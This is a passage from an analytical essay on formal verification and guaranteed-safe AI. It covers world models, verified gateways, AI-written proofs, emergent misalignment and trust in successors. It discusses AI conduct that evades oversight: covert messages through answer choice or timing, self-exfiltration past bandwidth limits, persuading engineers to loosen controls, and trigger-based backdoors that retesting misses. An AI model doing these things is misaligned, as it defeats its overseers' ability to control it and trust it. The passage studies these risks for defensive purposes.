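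Shorter guarantees don't stop the risk limits from accumulating either. If a developer certifies a system for 1,000 steps at a time, with a risk of at most 1% each time, the limits still add up to 100% over a hundred periods. Renewal helps only if the developer uses it to correct the model, or to stop the system when the model's predictions have been poor.

### The states that the system brings about

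The inequality requires the model to be accurate in every state the system can reach. But the data for checking the model come from states already observed, and a capable system may reach new ones.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that people rarely use. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the model's data didn't include the forklifts that drive there.

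Choosing actions by their predicted results makes this worse. Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 routes, each with a true collision risk of 1%. The model is exactly right about 999 of them but predicts a risk of 0 for the last one. Its average error is only $10^{-5}$, but a robot that picks the route with the lowest predicted risk will always take the last one, where the error is 0.01, a thousand times the average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, note that optimisation in general can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. So a certifier can't rely on a model's average accuracy, no matter how large the test is.

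Delgrange suggests having the verifier mark such routes as uncertified. This would protect the guarantee, provided the verifier can detect where the model is unreliable, but the robot would have to give up a shortcut that might be safe. That's a modest loss in a warehouse, but it would be much larger for a general-purpose assistant, because people want it to handle situations nobody has prepared for.

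A system can also change familiar surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate a safety record built up among more cautious drivers. They say developers should assume such changes will occur, since powerful AI will itself create new situations.

### People who read the output

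People respond to what a system tells them, and the system chooses what to tell them, whereas a shelf stays where it is whatever the robot plans to do. The system can therefore give readers beliefs that none of them has held before, and a model would have to predict how they would act on those beliefs. Their reactions may depend on whom they talk to and what they have heard about AI. The system might also know far more about persuasion than the people who wrote the model.

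Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself be an AGI. They propose that the model instead assign each person a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier be required to check all of them.

Suppose an assistant sends advice to an operator who can override the tank's valve. If the model allows the operator to do anything, the operator may hold the valve open and flood the building. Then no assistant could pass, not even one that sends nothing. If the model assumes that the operator will never open the valve when the tank's level is 8 or more, whatever the advice, the proof is easy, but it ignores the main danger, that the assistant might persuade the operator to do so. A useful model would have to specify which messages could persuade the operator.

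One reader of Ammann's post asked how anybody could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another took the post to imply an answer, that we assume people are safe from any message below a certain number of bits. This idea builds on Ammann's proposed defence against hidden messages, which requires the AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit.

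The defence works for requests with a single right answer, such as the prime factors of 91. A report on a merger has many acceptable versions, and for such cases Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice between them can carry. Even at one bit per choice, 20 choices allow about a million different messages. Ammann also notes that the AI might convey information by how long it takes to answer.

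Bengio's predictor has the same difficulty. It would only answer questions, but people would read the answers and act on them.

Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. The method is also less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out over many people. For example, a power company can predict a city's demand for electricity without predicting each household's. A general-purpose assistant deals with individuals, so its most common use is outside the area where Ammann expects the method to work.

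### What critics and defenders have settled

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the software on the Perseverance Mars lander fail, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model of the world. Nobody disputes this now, and Barwise made the same point about ordinary programs in 1989.

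Dickson also complains that the advocates promise failure rates of 0%. That is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly allows limits on probability. Ammann replies that a proof that something has at most a 1% chance of happening is still a guarantee. But the name is easy to misunderstand this way. One researcher who works on the approach commented that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the method is only one imperfect layer of protection among several.

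Dickson also argues that a model needs complete data about its starting point. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so data for whole bodies and minds won't be available soon. Ammann correctly answers that only exact predictions need complete data. For example, the tank proof works for any starting level up to 8, so nobody has to measure the level precisely. But the proof doesn't show that anybody can find equally convenient limits for a human body, which is a question for biologists.

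Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro for networks like transformers. Neither thinks this limit matters, because their verifier checks what the network proposes, not the network itself. Both sides therefore accept that formal verification won't show what a large network's goals are.

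### DNA and the choice of a narrower problem

Critics and defenders have argued most about DNA. Hatfield-Dodds said proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson pointed out that perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board might draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would check each order against it. This answers Hatfield-Dodds well, since he was criticising the paper with Tegmark and comparing a sequence with a list requires no knowledge of biology. The reply doesn't cover Dickson's criticism of the example from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which the AI has to assess the risk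 of each sequence itself.

Ammann defends the more ambitious version. Ammann argues that we could show a virus can't infect humans without simulating a body, by showing that none of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with the proteins on the cell's surface. This test would also forbid some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that a full system is too hard for current capabilities. The test would also establish less than the original specification, which covers toxic substances as well as viruses. The disagreement about lists is settled, but the one about prediction depends on how fast computational biology improves.

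### Moving the difficulty

Hatfield-Dodds's most general objection is that guaranteed safe AI shifts the problem without solving it. A developer who can't show directly that a system is safe must instead show that the world model is accurate enough and that the verifier is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer developers to spend that time asking what could go wrong and why.

Moving the problem to the world model can be worthwhile if that makes it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well. Developers might also reuse one world model for many AI systems. Both points apply best in areas like power grids and supply chains, where engineers already have good models. For an assistant that talks with people, the world model might be harder to build than the assistant.

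Dalrymple and colleagues had already given two answers to the worry that nobody can make an accurate enough world model. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is true and important, although explicit assumptions can still be wrong. The second is that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an AI needs to know only enough to make one dangerous plan work, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every such plan. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit.

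In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds welcomed monitoring a system while it runs, but said it would be pointless if anybody believed the guarantee. This objection fails because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check the condition. A flow meter on the tank would detect the wider pipe as soon as 5 units came in, and a backup device could then shut the valve for good. That would save the building if the tank had been empty. If the level was already 7, the water would reach 12 in the same step, too soon for the device to prevent the flood. So a monitor is useful when the first sign of a bad model comes before the disaster.

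### Disputes that rest on forecasts

Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the work is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann had already argued in the post that many narrow applications could add up to wide protection. For instance, verified software would give attackers fewer openings, and verified controllers would help to secure power and water supplies. These benefits would not depend on an AI's goals, but nobody has much evidence yet about whether they would protect against enough of what a hostile AI could do.

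It is also uncertain whether AI help will arrive in time. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with finding proofs, but thinks modelling and specification are harder. If that work needs a superintelligent AI, help will come too late. Ammann expects narrower AI systems to draft models and look for counterexamples while human experts stay in charge. In support, Ammann noted that success rates on a benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

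Events since then have favoured Ammann on proofs, and ARIA reorganised its programme partly because AI was advancing faster than it had expected. The question about modelling remains open. An AI can use a proof checker to find out immediately whether its proof is valid, but there is no comparable checker for a model of the human body. In his revised thesis, Ammann recognises that as AI does more of the proving, people will have to trust, and therefore audit, the specifications and assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. ARIA's projects may provide one for software, though probably not for open-ended systems.

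Finally, developers would have to accept the restrictions. Hatfield-Dodds argued in the talk that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that people could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it. Omohundro replied that an AI that takes only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved, so nobody needs AI with goals of its own. He agrees that a tool is easy to turn into an agent, and wants verified infrastructure that even a powerful AI couldn't subvert. That would be simpler, he says, if dangerous AI needed enormous data centres that governments could regulate, but recent results suggest that small models may be enough to cause harm. Mathematics can't settle whether companies and governments would agree to such limits, and ARIA judges that timely agreement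 has become less likely.

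## Verified components around an unverified model

Verified infrastructure, which Omohundro wants as a defence against hostile AI, became much more practical in 2026 because AI systems had become good at writing proofs. Before that, a proof about a useful piece of software could take a team of experts many years. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. In 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof was 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of work for each line of code.

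The proof shows that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The specification describes how the kernel should respond when a program asks it for something. The proof therefore rules out buffer overflows in the code, which are writes beyond the end of the memory set aside for some data. The original proof assumed that several other parts worked correctly, including the compiler, a few hundred lines of assembly code, the code that starts the machine, and the hardware. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, removing the assumption about the compiler. The developers also proved that the kernel enforces access rights, so one program can't change another's data without permission.

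### Turning tests into theorems

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

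Instead of writing a specification for each library from scratch, Claude made specifications from existing tests. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. If a fuzz test gives an image decoder a billion files and nothing goes wrong, the decoder is known to survive those billion files. The matching specification replaces them with every file up to a certain size:

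$$\text{for every file } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, the decoder exits normally on } x$$

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that code exits normally when run from 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. Exiting normally means having no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). Rocq, a proof assistant that works independently of Claude, checked the proofs.

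A Russian-language news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, lists some of the bugs. One image decoder failed only when the input was about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory was available, conditions that ordinary tests would rarely create. A counter in a decompression routine could underflow and make the program write outside the permitted memory. Libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, also had a vulnerability. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

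Published figures for the amount of proof differ widely. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof in 2009.

The property is much weaker than seL4's, however. A decoder that turned every file into a blank picture would satisfy it. The weaker property also let the project cover so many libraries, because a crash means the same thing in all of them and nobody had to write down what each library is for. The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a model of Linux. Most phones and computers have other processors and run different compiled code, although their users still benefit when somebody fixes a bug in the source.

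Verifying more ambitious properties now takes less time and money too. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is one person's account of using AI, through ordinary consumer subscriptions, to build a verified system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The author, a formal-methods specialist, doesn't claim that other people could do the same.

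### Where verified systems have failed

Researchers have repeatedly found bugs in verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate data across several computers. Some crashed servers, some gave clients wrong results, and some invalidated the verification. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, such as the routines that read messages from the network. Others were in specifications and verification tools.

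Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers on randomly generated programs and found that every one sometimes silently produced wrong code. CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning, did far better than the others. The errors the researchers found in it came from stages without a proof and from an incomplete description of the processor. After the developers dealt with these, the researchers found no more wrong code in about six years of computer time.

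A more recent case involves Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz-testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. They also found a denial-of-service vulnerability in the program, which no specification had ruled out.

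This record supports the use of proof, because the proved parts held up well. It also shows where to look for flaws, and a capable AI would be good at finding them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that, from source code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of 21 known bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models may have remembered some of the bugs from their training data, but of the nine that no model recognised when asked, the three models found none, one and five respectively.

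In a separate test, the same method found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that other security checks rely on. The flaw could have let the chip run firmware it hadn't checked. If verified software surrounds a model that can find flaws like this, a certifier has to treat the proof's assumptions about hardware and firmware as possible targets.

Keles thinks people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved. In the past, when a team spent years verifying something like seL4, the team's reputation depended on proving something nontrivial, and other researchers checked that it had. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of verified software by a thousand, and doubts that those habits can keep up. De Millo and colleagues worried that nobody would read the proofs, a concern that has now shifted to the specifications.

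### What an access rule leaves open

Developers are also building verified components for AI systems themselves. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by ARIA to produce machine-checked software for serving language models. Such software often handles requests from several customers on the same processor. If it fails to isolate them, one customer's data can leak to another. A proof could rule out certain failures of this kind.

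Another system, FlashProve, produces a cryptographic proof for each reply so that a user can confirm which model wrote it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve's developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but generating proofs raises the cost per processor to roughly 72 times normal. The developers also warn that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code may not match exactly.

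FlashProve would be useful to a certifier, because a certificate for one model is worthless if the company secretly serves another. But it can prove that a reply came from the certified model even when the reply is a lie.

To see how far verified components can go, suppose a company lets an AI assistant email its accounts department. Every message passes through a gateway, a small program that somebody has verified. The gateway sends a message only if it is addressed to one of three named colleagues and consists of plain text, at most 500 characters long, with no links or attachments. Assume that the specification, the tools and the hardware are all in order. The theorem is then:

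> For every model $M$, every message that the gateway sends for $M$ has an approved recipient and an approved format.

This theorem is very useful because it holds for every model, regardless of size or goals, since its proof depends only on the gateway's code. For the same reason, it can't establish anything about a model's goals. If it implied that this assistant's goals were benign, it would imply the same about every other model the company could put behind the gateway, including one trained to defraud the company. Adding a verified kernel and a verified chip wouldn't help if their theorems also hold for every model. To certify this assistant's goals, the certifier needs a premise about its particular model, and nobody knows how to prove the one required.

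Suppose the assistant writes to a colleague, "Hartley Supplies has changed banks. Please pay Friday's invoice into the account ending 4417." The recipient and format are fine. The message is helpful if the supplier has changed banks, but if the assistant made this up, the company may send £80,000 to a thief. The text is identical in both cases, so no rule about the text alone can allow the honest message and block the fraudulent one. The harm happens when a person believes the message and acts on it, and the theorem doesn't cover beliefs or payments.

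The same limit applies to programs that run on seL4. The kernel can stop an email program from reading another program's files, but if the email program is allowed to use the network, the kernel's proof doesn't cover what the program writes.

The company could make the gateway stricter by allowing only the sentence "Invoice [number] is due on [date]", with the number and date copied from the company's records. The assistant could then no longer invent a bank account, but it could still leave out an invoice that somebody needed to know about. It also couldn't answer questions, which may be what the company wanted it for. Or the company could have a second AI approve each message. The gateway could then provably send only approved messages, but the approval would be only as good as the second AI's judgement.

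A better approach may be to prove a limit on the system that could do the damage. Suppose the company's payment system provably sends at most £5,000 a day, in total, to accounts that two managers haven't approved. That limits the company's losses to unapproved accounts, whatever the assistant writes and whoever else believes it. This behavioural bound covers persuasion without requiring a model of how colleagues react to emails. The assistant would have to fool both managers to get around it.

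Omohundro wants roughly this kind of protection. He thinks the practical approach is to design systems so that adversaries "in a specified class" provably can't break specified safety criteria, and he requires that "our social mechanisms not be vulnerable to manipulative interactions". The payment rule meets this requirement against adversaries who can persuade only one of the managers. But the rule covers only payments, and we can't list everything else an assistant might talk people into doing. It could persuade a colleague to read out a password over the phone, or to blame an innocent employee for the missing money. A general guarantee against manipulation would need a model of human behaviour, which the advocates of guaranteed safe AI don't have.

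### What cheap proofs change

Machine-written proofs remove the objection that useful proofs are too long and laborious. Anthropic used Claude to turn Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the run took 11 days and needed only occasional human guidance. A proof checker can check all those lines, so nobody has to read them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

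No one has to trust the AI that writes the proofs either, since the checker rejects invalid ones. ARIA wrote in its call for the projects that include Keystone that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Developers could therefore use even a model they suspect of having bad goals to verify their software, provided that people understand and approve the specification.

People do have to understand the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state:

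$$a^n + b^n = c^n \text{ has no solution in positive whole numbers when } n > 2.$$

Mathematicians agreed centuries ago on the statements of some theorems they wanted to prove, but nobody has a comparable formal statement of "the system's goals are benign". The candidates so far either cover only outcomes or depend on beliefs and utilities that nobody can find in a trained network. An AI could draft many more candidates, but checking proofs won't show which of them express what people intend.

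Anthropic's bug tests give some idea of how much a specification helps. Each of the 21 bugs violated a rule that the program was supposed to follow, and the researchers tried each method with and without telling the model the rule. When Claude Mythos 5 attempted an informal proof that the code was correct, it found eight of the bugs without the rules and all 21 with them, Help Net Security reports. With agentic code review, in which the model examines the code and tests its own suspicions, it found 11 without the rules and 20 with them. The model could infer some of the rules, and it will probably get better at this. But these programs had fairly clear purposes, such as decoding images or storing data, so their rules should have been much easier to infer than a rule about what an open-ended assistant ought to want.

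Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, reach a similar view in *The proof is in the spec*. They think the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specification and modelling. Kleppmann predicted this a year earlier, though he also thought that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand, which is probably true of most software. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and warns of a gap between each level and the next. Making proofs easier to produce helps mainly with the gap between the specification and the implementation, but for an AI's goals, the gap between what people want and the specification is at least as wide.

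Using AI to write proofs may not make large networks much easier to verify either. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal worked on both the Anthropic project and the earlier proofs about tiny networks that pick the largest of four numbers. The two projects differ enormously in scale, surely in part because of what they were verifying. Programmers usually have a reason for thinking that their code won't write outside its memory, and an AI can look for that reason and turn it into a proof. But a trained network may behave well only because many small errors happen to cancel, in which case there may be no short proof to find.

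Some practical barriers also remain for ordinary software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification is rare: missing tools, high costs, and the chance that nobody will adopt the verified code. Old languages such as COBOL may have no precise mathematical definition to base a proof on. Proving properties of compiled code, as Anthropic and Theorem did, avoids the need to define each language separately, but banks may still be unwilling to replace programs that seem to work.

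### The case for building them anyway

Optimists can accept all this and still think that verified components are among the best defences available. Clark Barrett, a co-creator of Reluplex, has co-founded a company to verify software with AI. He says in Metz's *Cyber Defence* that people can now do something that "was not possible before". On the evidence of the past year, he is right. Metz adds that designers still can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use a program, but attackers are much worse off when most of the usual ways in are closed.

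Several important dangers, such as a model copying itself out of a data centre, depend much less on persuasion or not at all. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If a verified gateway lets at most 1 gigabyte a day leave the data centre, the model would need more than a year to copy itself out by that route, though compression might shorten this somewhat. The limit works equally well whatever the model's goals are, and it still leaves room for a great deal of ordinary text.

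Security specialists seem to value verification for this kind of protection. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the most important ways to improve AI security. Formal verification came ninth, with the stated purpose of preventing specific dangerous actions, such as unauthorised copying of data out of a system. Rules about what AI agents may do came third. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, which the paper discloses. A June 2026 survey of formal-methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving has a similar focus. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) gives its question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. That question is about the infrastructure around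 a model, so a favourable answer would be good news even if the model's goals stayed unknown.

The protection these verified components give depends partly on the people who run them. The model could not compute its way past the gateway's limit of 1 gigabyte a day, but an engineer could raise the limit if the model persuaded them that the company urgently needed a higher one.

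## When the system changes after certification

If the engineer raised the gateway's limit, the proof would be as sound as before, but it would be about a gateway the company no longer uses. A proof about a model can go out of date in the same way, because it covers one set of parameters in one configuration, and deployed systems change often.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the old proof |
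|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The developer trains the assistant on new examples of customer service | It is about a different network |
| Stored memory | The assistant saves a note that a certain supplier is reliable | The assistant may now answer the same message differently |
| Tools | A command that used to print text now pays an invoice | The same output has different consequences |
| Context | A conversation grows far longer than any in the tests | It may cover only shorter inputs |
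| Successors | The assistant writes code and training data for its replacement | It doesn't cover the replacement |

Memory and long contexts are the easiest of these to handle in principle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) counts an agent's memory as part of what it observes, so a proof that covers every observation also covers any note the agent might save. But current verifiers for large networks cover only small regions around chosen inputs, and a year of notes could move an assistant's inputs well outside those regions. A new tool changes the world model, as the wider pipe did for the water tank.

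The theorem about the gateway holds for every model, so it still applies however the assistant is retrained. A claim about the assistant's goals depends on the assistant's parameters, so it may no longer be true after retraining.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans, and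 others gave dangerous advice. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

The researchers trained other models for comparison:

- A model trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.
- A model trained on the same insecure code gave practically none if the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.
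- A model trained to accept harmful requests gave far fewer misaligned answers than the insecure-code model, so a general loss of inhibition doesn't explain the result.
- A model trained to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and almost none otherwise.

The effect also appeared, more weakly, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50%. A follow-up paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), found broad misalignment after about the simplest possible change to one of a model's weight matrices.

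A certifier who had approved GPT-4o and then read a description of this update would have found it short, exact and entirely about code. Even reading the code wouldn't have been enough, since the same code had a different effect in the computer-security class comparison, where the users' requests were different. A certifier therefore can't assume that a small or narrow update leaves a model's dispositions unchanged. Retesting might also miss a change, because testers who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong with the last model in the list.

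These experiments measured answers to questions, and most of the answers were still acceptable, so the results don't show that the model acquired a stable new goal. But even if no goal changed, evidence that the old model behaved well was no longer good evidence that the new one would.

### An agent that must trust its successor

When an AI creates its successor, the AI itself may have to decide what to trust. Researchers have already built coding agents that generate and evaluate changes to their own code. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) want an agent to reason reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

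Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved the action safe, and is considering building a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't predict everything the successor will do, or it wouldn't need the successor. So it has to reason in general terms that the successor will act only if it has proved the action safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

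Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the agent can't justify the claim that whatever the successor proves is true, if both of them use the same formal system. Call the system $T$, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$". For each statement $\varphi$ of the form "this action is safe", the agent needs to prove $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$. Löb's theorem, which applies to any system that contains ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list, says:

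$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

If $T$ proved that any proof in $T$ that flooding the building is safe could be trusted, then by Löb's theorem $T$ would also prove that flooding the building is safe. An agent that could prove that its successor's proofs could be trusted for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, so its own proofs would be worthless.

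The case where $\varphi$ is "0 = 1" may be more familiar. Since 0 = 1 is false, $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$ means that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that $T$ is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_5$ can approve a successor that uses $T_4$, which can approve one that uses $T_3$. After five generations, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve a successor this way. Each agent can also prove less than the agent that built it.

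The Löbian obstacle doesn't show that the successor is dangerous. People who trust $T$ can see from outside that the successor's proofs are reliable. The original agent could also check a proof from the successor before each action. It then wouldn't need a general claim about proofs it hasn't seen, but it would have to approve every action the successor takes.

### Ways around the obstacle

One of the 2013 paper's partial solutions, Marcello's Waterfall, uses an endless sequence of formal systems, each of which can be used to verify the next, so the line of successors never runs out. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, it suffers from the "procrastination paradox". Suppose an agent's goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. It trusts its successor to make sure this happens, so it is willing to leave the button unpressed. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody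 ever presses the button. Two other constructions, parametric polymorphism and the Consistency Waterfall, avoid the paradox.

Other results hold only in certain environments. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier proved that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if the agents can prove some basic favourable facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that causal graphs with a particular structure meet these conditions. The conditions would be hard to establish for an open-ended system, because it can't choose its environment.

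Another approach is to stop requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues sketch theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version, given the chance.

Such an agent doesn't always trust itself. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it picks each action separately and thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red. Then red is worth $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ dollars and green is worth $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, so it chooses red. It would do better to turn itself into an agent that always chooses green.

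The main theorem therefore assumes the agent has no coordination problems of this kind. It also assumes each self-modification changes only one of the agent's responses and can't force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Under these and a few other assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unmodified.

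The theorem holds whether or not the utility function is a good one. An agent that wants to defraud its owner would be just as willing to leave itself unchanged. So the result could help preserve a benign goal that was already established, but not establish one. Like the theorems about corrigible agents, it applies to an agent that maximises a known formula by definition, and nobody has shown that a trained network does this. Demski and colleagues say that such theorems have a long way to go before they offer much practical advice.

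### Predicting the effect of an update

Gumbau Mezquita proves a limit on how well a certifier outside the system can predict whether an update will preserve safety. In the preprint's setup, a computable rule turns each program into its next version. For certain rules and safety properties, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

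The preprint concludes that no algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe unless the system's behaviour has stopped changing. The preprint's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update makes the program give an output only for the input 0. No algorithm can determine for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe, because that requires knowing whether the program was safe to begin with. But if the certifier already knows that the program was safe, the question is easy to answer, because the update always makes a safe program unsafe.

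Some systems also stay provably safe while they keep changing. Suppose the tank controller switches every night between shutting the valve at 8 units and shutting it at 7. With the original pipe, the level stays at or below 8 under both rules, so a single proof covers every night.

However, the preprint's conclusion is right for some kinds of update. A program might do nothing today but carry the text of another program and start running it at midnight. It is safe today, but no algorithm can always tell whether such a program will be safe tomorrow, because that algorithm would solve the halting problem. A similar limit applies to an AI that might replace itself with any code, although some of its updates may still be easy to prove safe.

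Under Gumbau Mezquita's result, the developer can still limit the system to a small set of permitted updates, or stop it after each update and verify it again before it resumes. If the system keeps running during the check, it runs uncertified until the check ends. With daily updates and a check that takes two days, it would never run with a current certificate.

### Freezing the system

The simplest remedy is to forbid changes. A developer who freezes the parameters, the tools and the permitted length of context still has the system that was certified, provided that the proof covers everything the memory might contain. But the system then can't learn from its mistakes or acquire new skills, and the developer can't repair a fault without certifying the system again. The system's surroundings will still change, so a behavioural bound may fail even if the system stays the same.

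If someone had proved a property about a network's goals, freezing its parameters would preserve that property as long as the goals depended only on the parameters. Freezing them wouldn't be enough if the goals also depended on notes the system had saved. A frozen assistant could also write code for a successor with different goals.

### Proving each update

A developer could instead let the AI system change, but apply each update only after a checker has confirmed a proof that the new version has the required property. The Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent this. If people trust the checker and its formal system, and never let the AI replace either, nobody needs to prove within that formal system that it can be trusted.

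Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would then need its own supervisor, and so on endlessly. This argument relies on the assumption that a weaker supervisor sees only a limited part of the system's behaviour. A proof checker doesn't have this limitation, because it can confirm a statement about infinitely many inputs by checking a finite proof. The drawback is that it will reject every good update for which nobody can find a proof. For a large network, that could be nearly every good update.

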